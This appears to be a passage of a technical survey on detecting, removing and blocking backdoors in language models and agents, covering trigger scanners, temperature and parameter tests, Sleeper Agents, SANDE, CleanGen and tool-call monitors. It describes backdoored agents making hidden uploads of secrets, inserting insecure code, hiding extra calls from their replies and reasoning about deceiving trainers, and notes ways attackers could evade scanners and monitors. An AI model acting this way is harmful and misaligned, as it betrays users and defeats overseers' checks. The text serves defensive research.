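
*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger. The scanner depends on two findings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a tester can get a model to reproduce parts of them. The trigger also causes distinctive patterns in the model's output probabilities and attention heads.

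The scanner first makes the model generate text that may come from its training data, then picks out recurring strings. It tries these strings as triggers and ranks them by the patterns they produce. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the target, and it only has to run the model, not retrain it. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model could not use it.

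AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and did better than BAIT and ICLScan. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also rebuilt working triggers for most of the six models with backdoors for insecure code, a target that varies more than a fixed sentence.

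*ICLScan* presents a detection method for people who can only query a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues noted that the method needs full knowledge of the target behaviour, which someone checking an unfamiliar model would rarely have.

If the trigger is a topic or style, there may be no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

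At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 texts to collect ten related ones, and even those might reveal only the general topic. The paper's scoring method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a person reading the list would have to recognise which of the three mattered.

The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also activate backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because some models answer harmful requests fairly often without a backdoor, as Mistral did in the benchmark described earlier. An attacker could also train a model so that phrases similar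 to the trigger don't activate the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists this among the cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might miss.

A trigger that depends on meaning can be hard to find even when the target behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known backdoor action to the circumstances that cause it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods search for changes to the model's internal activations that produce the action, then compare those changes with features that people can interpret. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

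*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and write out its trigger. The developer could then use that trigger to remove the backdoor.

A US intelligence research programme spent several years on the same problem. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion, which means working backwards to the trigger, arguably the programme's most successful approach. But it also concludes that large language models accept so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are no longer practical. BAIT partly avoids this problem by trying only single first tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner partly avoids it by getting its candidates from the model's own output.

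The programme also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data without any attacker. For example, an image model might learn to associate cows with grass. A scanner that detects such a shortcut has found a real flaw, but not evidence of sabotage.

### Testing a model without its trigger

Pallakonda and colleagues tried three ways to find their hidden tool call before anyone uses the model. Their control was the model trained only on the clean copies.

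The first tests, four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy, did not distinguish the poisoned models from the control. On a test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model and its control scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the control. The one large difference, on a test of social bias, appeared at only one model size and may have been chance. These benchmarks average over ordinary prompts, on which the backdoored model behaves like a clean one.

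The second test was to raise the temperature. If a model gives token i a probability p_i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$P_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose that, without the trigger, a backdoored model has a 0.1% chance of starting the extra call and a 99.9% chance of responding normally. At a temperature of 2, the chance of starting the call rises to about 3.1%. Once the model has started, it will probably finish, because training has made the rest of the call very likely. A clean model would give that particular call such a low probability that it would remain very unlikely even after a large relative increase.

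| Temperature | Poisoned models making the extra call on ordinary prompts | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0–2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1–4.1% | 0% |

The control never made the call in 12,000 trials at high temperature. At the lowest rate among the poisoned models, about 150 independent trials would give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. The earlier example, with the trigger in one prompt in 100,000, required about 300,000 prompts for the same chance.

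Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact text of the call, but a real tester would not know it and would have to recognise the call some other way. They propose software that recognises dangerous calls in general, but they have not tested it on other calls. At a temperature of 2, a clean model can also write strange things, so an unfamiliar tool call would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Reinforcement learning barely changed the attack at normal settings but made the call appear somewhat less often at high temperatures, so an attacker might be able to train the model to pass this test.

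The third test compares parameters. Fine-tuning always changes a model's parameters, so the question is whether the suspect model has changed more than a clean fine-tune would have. Pallakonda and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_w |F_{\text{tuned}}(w) - F_{\text{base}}(w)|.$$

Here F(w) is the share of parameters with a value of at most w. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the largest D for any block of parameters was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 for the control. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.0410 with the backdoor and 0.0280 for the control.

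The larger clean model had changed about four times as much as the smaller poisoned one, so no single threshold would work for both. The tester needs a matching control, and to make one they need to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, which the publisher can lie about. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how closely the control has to match.

The gap between poisoned and clean was also proportionally smaller in the larger model, at 1.46 times, than in the smaller one, at 2.20 times. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Reese and colleagues also found that analysing parameters works best on small models when a set of reference models is available, and much less well on large, complex models.

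### Why safety training may not remove it

Further training can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues described a backdoor that made a model write insecure code depending on the year in the prompt. It could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it.

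The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the researchers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but they did not show that every backdoor will. In studies described earlier, further training on clean data slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, while Syros and colleagues' coding backdoor survived a short round of reinforcement learning.

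Later work made the *Sleeper Agents* result less discouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, a probe scored a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though their training examples did not include the trigger. But a probe detects the backdoor while it is active, so it helps in testing before use only if a test prompt contains the trigger.

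The other advance is latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activations until bad behaviour appears, then train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. They do not need to search for a prompt that causes the behaviour. In the models they tested, this improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. As with the probes, the results come from a few experimental models, and the method may work less well on a backdoor designed to resist it.

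### How SANDE removes a backdoor

SANDE, the removal method by Li, Chen and colleagues, also uses a substitute for an unknown trigger. Its main step is overwrite training, which is easiest to explain when the developer knows the trigger. The developer takes clean examples, adds the trigger to each prompt, and trains the model to give the clean answer straight away. The loss is

$$-\sum \log P(y \mid x^*).$$

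For the question about the capital of France, the model learns to answer just "Paris" when the trigger is present, instead of the marker followed by "Paris". Raising the probability of "Paris" as the first word lowers the probability of the marker, because the probabilities of all possible first words add up to 1.

Li and colleagues trained the model towards the clean answer instead of training it to make the whole poisoned output less likely. The poisoned output includes the correct answer as well as the target text, so making all of it less likely may leave the model worse at answering the question. This risk matters most for insertion backdoors, because a replacement backdoor's output contains no correct answer.

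If the trigger is unknown but the target text is known, SANDE first learns an imitation of the trigger, which Li and colleagues call a parrot prompt. It is not readable text but a series of embeddings, or lists of numbers, placed before an ordinary prompt. The method then has two stages:

1. *Simulate.* The developer freezes the model and adjusts only the parrot prompt p, so that the model writes the target text. The loss is −log P(r | p, x).
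2. *Eliminate.* The developer freezes the parrot prompt and trains the model to give the clean answer when the parrot prompt is present. The loss is −log P(y | p, x).

The second stage is overwrite training with the parrot prompt in place of the real trigger. If the two affect the model in much the same way, breaking the link between the parrot prompt and the insult also breaks the real trigger's link to the insult. On one Nvidia H800 GPU, the process took about 40 minutes for Llama 2 and 20 minutes for Qwen1.5.

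A third version, SANDE-P, needs only part of the target text, which in the experiments was the first token. One token may be enough because the rest of the target text depends heavily on the first token, which is also why BAIT works. If the model no longer starts the insult, it is unlikely to write the rest.

A scanner such as BAIT could supply the missing text if nobody has noticed it in the model's output.

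### How well removal works

Li and colleagues tested removal on four backdoored models, made by planting a backdoor in Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 through either Stanford Alpaca or OpenOrca. For removal, they used 10,000 clean examples from either the dataset that had carried the backdoor or the other one. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four models, all of which had rates of almost 100% before removal. The last column gives the largest drop in score on any of three sets of exam questions when the clean examples came from the dataset that had carried the backdoor.

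| Method | What the developer needs, besides clean examples | Attack success, same dataset | Attack success, other dataset | Largest drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing more | 94.88–99.92% | 1.15–99.05% | 0.4 |
| NAD | Nothing more | 82.63–93.81% | 0.01–97.02% | 3.8 |
| Fine-mixing | A clean version of the model | 0% | 0% | 5.6 |
| Overwrite training | The trigger | 0–0.02% | 0% | 1.9 |
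| SANDE | The target text | 0–0.34% | 0–0.05% | 5.4 |
| SANDE-P | The first token of the target text | 0–0.13% | 0–0.19% | 6.8 |

NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the backdoored model to imitate the copy. Fine-mixing replaces some of the backdoored model's parameters with those of a clean version, then fine-tunes the result. Li and colleagues also tried DPO, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, but the attack's success rate stayed at 99.8% or more.

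When the clean examples came from the same dataset, ordinary fine-tuning barely affected the backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues' results would suggest. With the other dataset, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 5.66% and 1.15% on the two Llama 2 models but left it at about 99% on both Qwen1.5 models. NAD with that dataset removed three of the four backdoors, failing on one of the Qwen1.5 models.

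Li and colleagues don't explain this difference. One possible reason is that a model has already learned most of what it can from a familiar dataset, so further training on that dataset changes its parameters very little. Unfamiliar data may change them more and disturb the backdoor. The Llama 2 backdoors may also have been easier to disturb because the researchers planted them using a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each update) they used for Qwen1.5. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and a developer could not tell in advance which result to expect.

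SANDE gave consistent results on both models and both datasets, but it reduced general ability more than overwrite training with the real trigger did. Li and colleagues conclude that the parrot prompt is a less effective substitute for the real trigger. When SANDE used the same dataset, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam, by 0.2 to 2.8 points.

SANDE also removed four other combinations of trigger and insult from Qwen1.5, leaving a success rate of at most about 1.3%. It worked as well on a backdoor that chose among several insults, and moving the parrot prompt made almost no difference.

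All of these backdoors put a short, fixed text at the start of the answer. SANDE's first stage trains the parrot prompt to produce text there, so a backdoor that inserts a line in the middle of a program would need a different version of the method. Overwrite training with a known trigger should adapt more easily, because it needs only triggered prompts and clean answers. For the hidden tool call, those answers would contain only the correct call. Li and colleagues tested neither code nor tool calls.

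As with the original attack, they did not measure how good the repaired models' answers were when the trigger was present. Those answers are probably good, because the training pairs the trigger or its imitation with correct answers, but they could easily have tested this directly.

### Choosing a removal method

A developer who has fine-tuned a trusted model on suspect data can use the original model as the clean version for fine-mixing, or discard the suspect data and fine-tune the original again. Neither option helps if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, because the original then has the backdoor too.

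CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires less information than SANDE. The developer needs a small set of clean examples and access to the parameters, but not the trigger, the target text or a clean version of the model. CROW uses the observation that a trigger makes a backdoored model's internal representations change less smoothly from one layer to the next. During fine-tuning, it disturbs the input embeddings to cause similar changes and trains the model to keep representations consistent between neighbouring layers. Min and colleagues tested it on steering, refusal and code-injection backdoors in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

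SANDE suppresses one specific text that the developer has identified. CROW could in principle remove a backdoor that nobody has noticed, but only if the backdoor causes the expected jumps between layers. An attacker who knew about CROW could try to train a backdoor that avoids these jumps.

Removing only the part of the model that carries the backdoor might avoid the loss of general ability. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for that part in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, where a harmless trigger switches the language from English to French or German. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But these features do not necessarily control what the model does next, so deleting them may leave the backdoor working. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch, but the researchers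 found them by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

### Checking that it is gone

Li and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could test the repaired models with it and report attack success rates near zero. A developer who uses SANDE without knowing the trigger can't run that test. They can check that the parrot prompt no longer produces the target text, but SANDE trains the model to pass that check, so passing it is only weak evidence that the real trigger no longer works.

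For a more independent check, the developer could learn a new parrot prompt from scratch and see whether any prompt can still easily bring back the target text. They could also add the target's first token to unrelated prompts, as BAIT does, or sample at a high temperature. These checks apply only to target text the developer already knows. A model can have more than one backdoor, and removing one that inserts an insult would not necessarily affect another that inserts a hidden tool call in response to a different trigger.

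Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they studied reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. They recommend checking where data and models come from, combined with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use.

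## Can the harm be stopped at run time?

A run-time defence works while the model is in use, so it can prevent harm from a backdoor that nobody has found or removed. Some replace suspicious words as the model writes them. Others check each tool call before the harness runs it, or limit what any call can do. These defences work best when the attacker wants text that a clean model would hardly ever write, or an action that the agent never needs.

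### Comparing each token with a second model

As noted earlier, a triggered model is almost certain of target text that a clean model finds improbable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, use this difference to filter text during generation. For each token x_t, their method, CleanGen, calculates a suspicion score:

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

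CleanGen scores a token by dividing the suspect model's probability for it by a reference model's. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and replaces it with one from the reference model. The suspect model then continues from there.

Suppose the suspect model starts its answer about the capital of France with the marker word, giving it a probability of 1. The reference model does not respond to the trigger, so it gives the marker a probability of only 0.0001 for the same prompt. The score is 1 ÷ 0.0001 = 10,000, far above the threshold, so CleanGen replaces the marker with the reference model's choice, which might be "Paris". If the suspect model had started with "Paris" at a probability of 0.9, and the reference model had given it 0.6, the score would have been 1.5 and CleanGen would have kept the word.

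The trigger is still in the prompt after a replacement, so the suspect model may start writing the marker again. CleanGen scores every token, so it can catch the repeat too. Because each token gets its own score, a short insertion isn't averaged out in a long answer.

The reference model has to divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model, but it can be less capable. Li, Xu and colleagues made their reference model by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. The reference model can even have its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. In tests with such reference models, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. CleanGen also needs the token probabilities of both models, so a customer who receives only text from a commercial service can't use it.

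Running a second model takes time. To reduce the delay, the suspect model writes k tokens ahead and the reference model scores them all in one pass. But if CleanGen rejects one of these tokens, it also has to throw away the ones after it. Suppose that it replaces a share q of tokens, independently of one another, and that one pass takes equally long on either model. The time per token, compared with using the suspect model alone, is then

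$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}.$$

The researchers measured q at 0.089, which gives 2.00 for k = 1, 1.43 for k = 4 and 2.21 for k = 20. The measured averages were somewhat lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, but followed the same pattern. They chose k = 4, which makes generation about 30% slower.

### How well CleanGen works

Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rates.

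| Target behaviour | No defence | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless print statement in Python code | 45% | 0% |
| Mention of a fast-food brand | 20% | 0% |
| Negative statements about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% |
| Harmful answer, single question | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful answer, second turn of a conversation | 65% | 2% |

The print statement is the clearest case of insertion. Fine-tuning on clean data only reduced how often it appeared from 45% to 38%. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters, removed it completely but lowered the model's score on a test of helpfulness from 5.02 to 2.90 out of 10. The score with CleanGen was 5.14. These scores are for ordinary prompts, so they don't measure whether the programs still worked after CleanGen removed the print statement.

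CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts, which left the answers about as good as before. That rate could still mean almost 30 replacements in a 600-token answer, so a single replacement is not evidence of a backdoor. CleanGen is therefore better at suppressing target text than at detecting that a model has been poisoned.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger that is hard to filter out of prompts because it is the emotional tone of the request, which can be worded in many ways. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time. The prompt filter ONION reduced this only to 99.45%, and so did SANDE, despite its success against the insult backdoors. CleanGen reduced it to zero, along with two other attacks that had succeeded 89.95% and 98.75% of the time. Scores on ordinary prompts changed by less than a percentage point.

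CleanGen probably did better because it checks the output and so doesn't need to recognise the trigger. But Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the whole reply closely matched one fixed sentence. A reply that gave the sentence and then a long, normal answer might have counted as a failed attack. The zero success rates are therefore good evidence that CleanGen stops attacks that replace the whole answer, but weaker evidence that it stops attacks that insert text into a normal one. Liu and colleagues also gave CleanGen a clean reference model trained for the same task, and they warn that the result may not hold without such a model.

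### Text that fits the task is harder to catch

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested CleanGen on a backdoored model made by merging, which combines the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one. One of the original models had a backdoor. The merged model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, judged whether two sentences meant the same, whether a sentence answered a question, and whether a tweet was hateful.

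One version of the attack aimed to make the model output a fixed word unrelated to the task, and the other aimed to make it output the wrong label, such as calling a harmless tweet hateful. The table gives the results without and with CleanGen. The accuracy figures are for ordinary inputs to the model with the fixed-word backdoor.

| Task | Fixed word | Wrong label | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
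| Same meaning | 100% → 0% | 95.8% → 72.4% | 74.4% → 65.2% |
| Answers the question | 100% → 0% | 96.4% → 70.0% | 84.6% → 59.4% |
| Hateful tweet | 100% → 0% | 95.8% → 71.4% | 84.8% → 56.8% |

The difference arises because the suspect model's probability can't be more than 1, so the score can't be more than 1 ÷ P_ref. To reach the threshold of 20, a token needs a probability of 5% or less under the reference model. An unrelated word easily meets that condition. But if the reference model gives the wrong label a probability of 30%, the score is at most 3.3, even if the backdoored model gives it a probability of 100%.

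A lower threshold would catch more wrong labels, but it would also replace more correct words where the suspect model is more accurate. In the original tests, thresholds from 5 to 50 all kept the attacks at 4% or below, but none of them depended on choosing between two plausible labels.

The loss of accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' test probably has a different cause. Their reference model had been trained to sort news articles by topic, so it was poorly suited to judging tweets, and each replacement swapped the better model's choice for the reference model's. Neither of the other two studies found a loss like this. The lower accuracy also makes the 70% figures look worse than they are. In the wrong-label test with CleanGen, the model mislabelled 30% to 39% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. If any wrong label counts as a successful attack, the trigger added about 32 to 42 percentage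 points.

Generated code can contain both kinds of target. A log message containing an arbitrary marker includes at least one token that a clean model would hardly ever write there. A weak encryption mode is more like the wrong label, because clean models sometimes suggest it too. If a reference model would choose the weak mode 10% of the time (an invented figure), the score could never exceed 10. CleanGen should therefore be better at catching added code than substituted code, while the opposite is true of static analysis.

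### Comparing two versions of the request

CleanGen's reference model must not share the suspect model's backdoor, but a user may not be able to check this. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the suspect model with itself, using two versions of the same request.

The method is designed for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe electronic circuits. The backdoors in the tests add a hidden register, a small piece of memory that stores a copy of the circuit's input. The circuit still works, and nobody can patch the chip once it has been made.

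These attacks can insert the register into working code. With the trigger and no defence, Qwen2.5-Coder added the register in 92.1% of tests on one benchmark, averaged over three attacks, and 45.9% of its circuits passed their functional tests, so at least 38% of the circuits both contained the register and passed. The same model trained on clean data passed 41.7% of the tests, so the register did not make the circuits less likely to work.

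The defence assumes that the trigger is in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit does. It has three steps:

1. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters shortens the request to its functional requirements. It might shorten "a neat 8-bit counter" to "8-bit counter".
2. The coding model scores every possible next token twice, once after reading the full request and once after reading the short one.
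3. The software combines the two sets of scores and gives the full request less weight when they disagree.

Write ℓ_full and ℓ_key for the scores from the full and short requests. The combined score is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}).$$

D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and β (1.5 by default) controls how strongly that difference reduces the full request's influence. If D is 0.1, the full request keeps 86% of its influence, so harmless remarks about style can still affect the code. If D is 2, it keeps only 5%.

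A stronger backdoor is therefore suppressed more. If the trigger shifts the scores by Δ, and D is about equal to Δ, the remaining shift is Δe^(−βΔ). This is largest when Δ is 1/β, where it equals 1/(βe), or about 0.25 with the default setting. Yang, Hu and colleagues assume that D is close to Δ but do not prove it, so their experiments are better evidence than the bound.

They tested three coding models with about 7 billion parameters against three kinds of trigger: a rare word, an extra sentence and an ordinary adjective. On VerilogEval, a set of 156 tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 89% to 2.2%. On ResBench, a set of 56 more realistic tasks, it fell from 93% to 1.4% according to one of their tables and 2.6% according to another, though both report the same setting.

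When GPT-5 rephrased the requests, the attacks still succeeded 24% of the time on average on VerilogEval. Rephrasing worked least well against the adjective trigger, where about half of the attacks still succeeded, because a paraphrase may replace the adjective with a synonym that also activates the backdoor.

The defence doesn't seem to make the circuits worse. DeepSeek-Coder passed 42.5% of the VerilogEval tests with it, compared with 42.3% for the model trained on clean data, and Qwen2.5-Coder passed 44.7% compared with 41.7%. The reported gain for CodeLlama is much larger, from 35.3% to 44.2%, but it is doubtful. CodeLlama's separate scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 132 or 84, not the full 156, so some may cover only part of the benchmark.

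The method can't help if the trigger is functional, meaning something the circuit must do, because the shortened request would still contain it and the two sets of scores would match. The same problem would arise in ordinary programming if the trigger were a kind of task, such as encryption. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that attackers have good reasons to avoid functional triggers, which might rarely come up or might cause a circuit to fail its tests. That is plausible for the three attacks they tested, but other researchers have successfully used topics and tasks as triggers.

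The small model also has to shorten requests correctly. Two engineers checked 100 of its outputs and found 80 complete, 17 with minor faults and 3 missing important requirements. Removing more of the request would strengthen the defence but make it less useful. When the researchers relied mainly on the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs, attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder never succeeded, but the model passed only 17.1% of the tests.

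### Checking tool calls before they run

A defender can check an agent's actions instead of its text. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for the hidden upload in *SilentCall*. It needs access only to the tool calls and the conversation, not to the agent's model.

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters first labels each call safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The call alone is often not enough to decide, because deleting a folder might be what one user asked for and have nothing to do with another user's question.

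The classifier was trained on 11,671 labelled tool calls that did not include the SilentCall upload. The researchers then tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, with several models as the judge.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
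| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version with Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, which clears almost 90% of the harmless calls that the classifier would have blocked. The smallest judge wrongly cleared two malicious calls, so detection was slightly worse than with the classifier alone. Sending the judge the warning calls as well as the critical ones raised the false-positive rate to 4.45% and caught no more malicious calls, because the classifier had already marked them all as critical.

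The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use. In the test, the judge examined 42.9% of calls, but the published rates imply that nearly a third of all calls were malicious. If almost every call were harmless, only about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would be roughly 200 milliseconds.

The monitor caught every malicious call in the test, but each one was the same upload placed in a different conversation. The result shows that the monitor recognises this upload reliably in many contexts, but not how well it would recognise other actions. An upload of stored passwords is also fairly easy to identify as dangerous. Back-Reveal's calls look like ordinary searches and would be a harder test.

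### Most alarms would be false

As with model scanners, a monitor that catches every malicious call can still produce mostly false alarms if such calls are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is malicious and that the monitor flags 1.73% of harmless calls. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 1}{0.0001 \times 1 + 0.9999 \times 0.0173} \approx 0.0057,$$

or about 1 in 174. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, it would be about 1 in 68. Both figures assume that the monitor keeps its perfect detection rate.

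An agent that makes 200 calls a day would trigger three or four false alarms. If the harness blocks flagged calls automatically, some legitimate tasks will fail. If it asks the user each time, the user may start approving every call, including a malicious one.

Repeated alarms from one agent are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. Once SilentCall's trigger date arrives, for example, the agent makes the extra call on nearly every request. If half of an agent's calls were malicious, about 98% of the alarms would be real. A company that can't investigate every alarm could therefore still investigate any agent whose alarm rate suddenly rises. This would not help against a backdoor that activates only once or twice. Also, by the time the pattern is clear, any malicious calls that users approved will already have run.

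### Asking the agent to check itself

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (June 2025) presents ReAgent, a method that uses the suspect model to monitor itself. ReAgent checks whether each action matches the reasoning the agent wrote before it. It also has the agent reconstruct the user's request from its reasoning alone, then compares the result with the real request.

If the file-counting agent's reasoning covered only the count, the call that writes the marker file would fail the first comparison. If the reasoning covered both actions, the agent might reconstruct the request as "count the files and write a marker", which would fail the second. The researchers report that ReAgent reduced attack success by up to 90% on database tasks.

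The method assumes that the backdoor affects how the agent acts but not how it checks its actions. That may be true of a backdoor that produces one narrow response to one trigger. It may not hold for models like those in *SilentCall*, which had learned to leave the extra call out of their replies. Such a model might still catch the call in a direct check, and Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test ReAgent. But a separate model without the same backdoor would be a safer judge.

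### Limiting what a call can do

Monitors can stop a malicious call only if they recognise it. Limits on the agent's tools apply even if the monitors miss the call, because the software that runs the calls, not the model, enforces them. A backdoor in the model therefore can't switch the limits off by itself.

Narrow permissions give the agent only the tools and files that its task needs. An agent that can count files in the "reports" folder but can't write anywhere would fail to create the marker file, even if it produced a valid call. The agent can still misuse the tools and files that its task requires. An assistant that sends invoices needs permission to send them, and a backdoor could change the amount or the recipient. For the same reason, checking calls against a policy did little against the prompt injections that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested.

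Isolation means running the agent on a separate or simulated computer with little or no access to other systems. Without an internet connection, the upload in *SilentCall* would fail, and a command that deleted files would destroy only the copies on that computer. But many tasks need the internet, and people normally take the agent's finished work out of isolation. If the agent put the attacker's line in a program, the line will run wherever someone later uses the program.

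A company can also keep passwords and access keys away from the agent. A separate program can hold the key and add it to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key. An upload of the agent's environment variables would then contain no keys. The account may still be at risk, because a backdoored agent could ask the program to make a request that the user doesn't want. The agent could also still read customer records and other private data that the task requires.

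These measures reduce the harm an agent can do, but they don't make its answers trustworthy. An agent whose only tool is a search engine can still insert a web address or a false statement into its report. Asking a person to approve payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo adds some protection, as long as the person sees the actual tool call and not just the agent's description of it.

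### Separating instructions from data

Some systems are built so that outside text can't control what the agent does. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, but never reads the web pages or emails that those calls return. A second model extracts information from that material but can't call tools.

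Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every call against security rules. Suppose a user asks the system to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the page might distort the summary, but it can't add another email or change the recipient, because the planning model fixed those steps before the system opened the page.

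CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, relies on the planning model to write a plan that follows the user's request. Its protection against a backdoor therefore depends on which model has the backdoor and where the trigger appears.

| Backdoored model | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | It can add a call to the plan | It never reads the trigger |
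| Reading model | It can alter the summary if it receives the triggering words | It can alter the summary but can't call tools |

The design should therefore stop a web page from activating a backdoor in the planning model, which an attacker could otherwise do just by publishing the trigger. It also limits a backdoor in the reading model to changing text rather than taking actions. That text can still do harm, for instance if the plan sends it to someone who relies on it.

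The remaining weakness is that a backdoored planning model could insert an attacker's call when its trigger appears in the user's own words, or in something like the date. The software would treat that call as part of the user's plan. The security rules might still block it, for example if it sent private data to an address the user never mentioned. A call that breaks no rule, such as one that writes a marker file to a folder the agent is allowed to use, would run.
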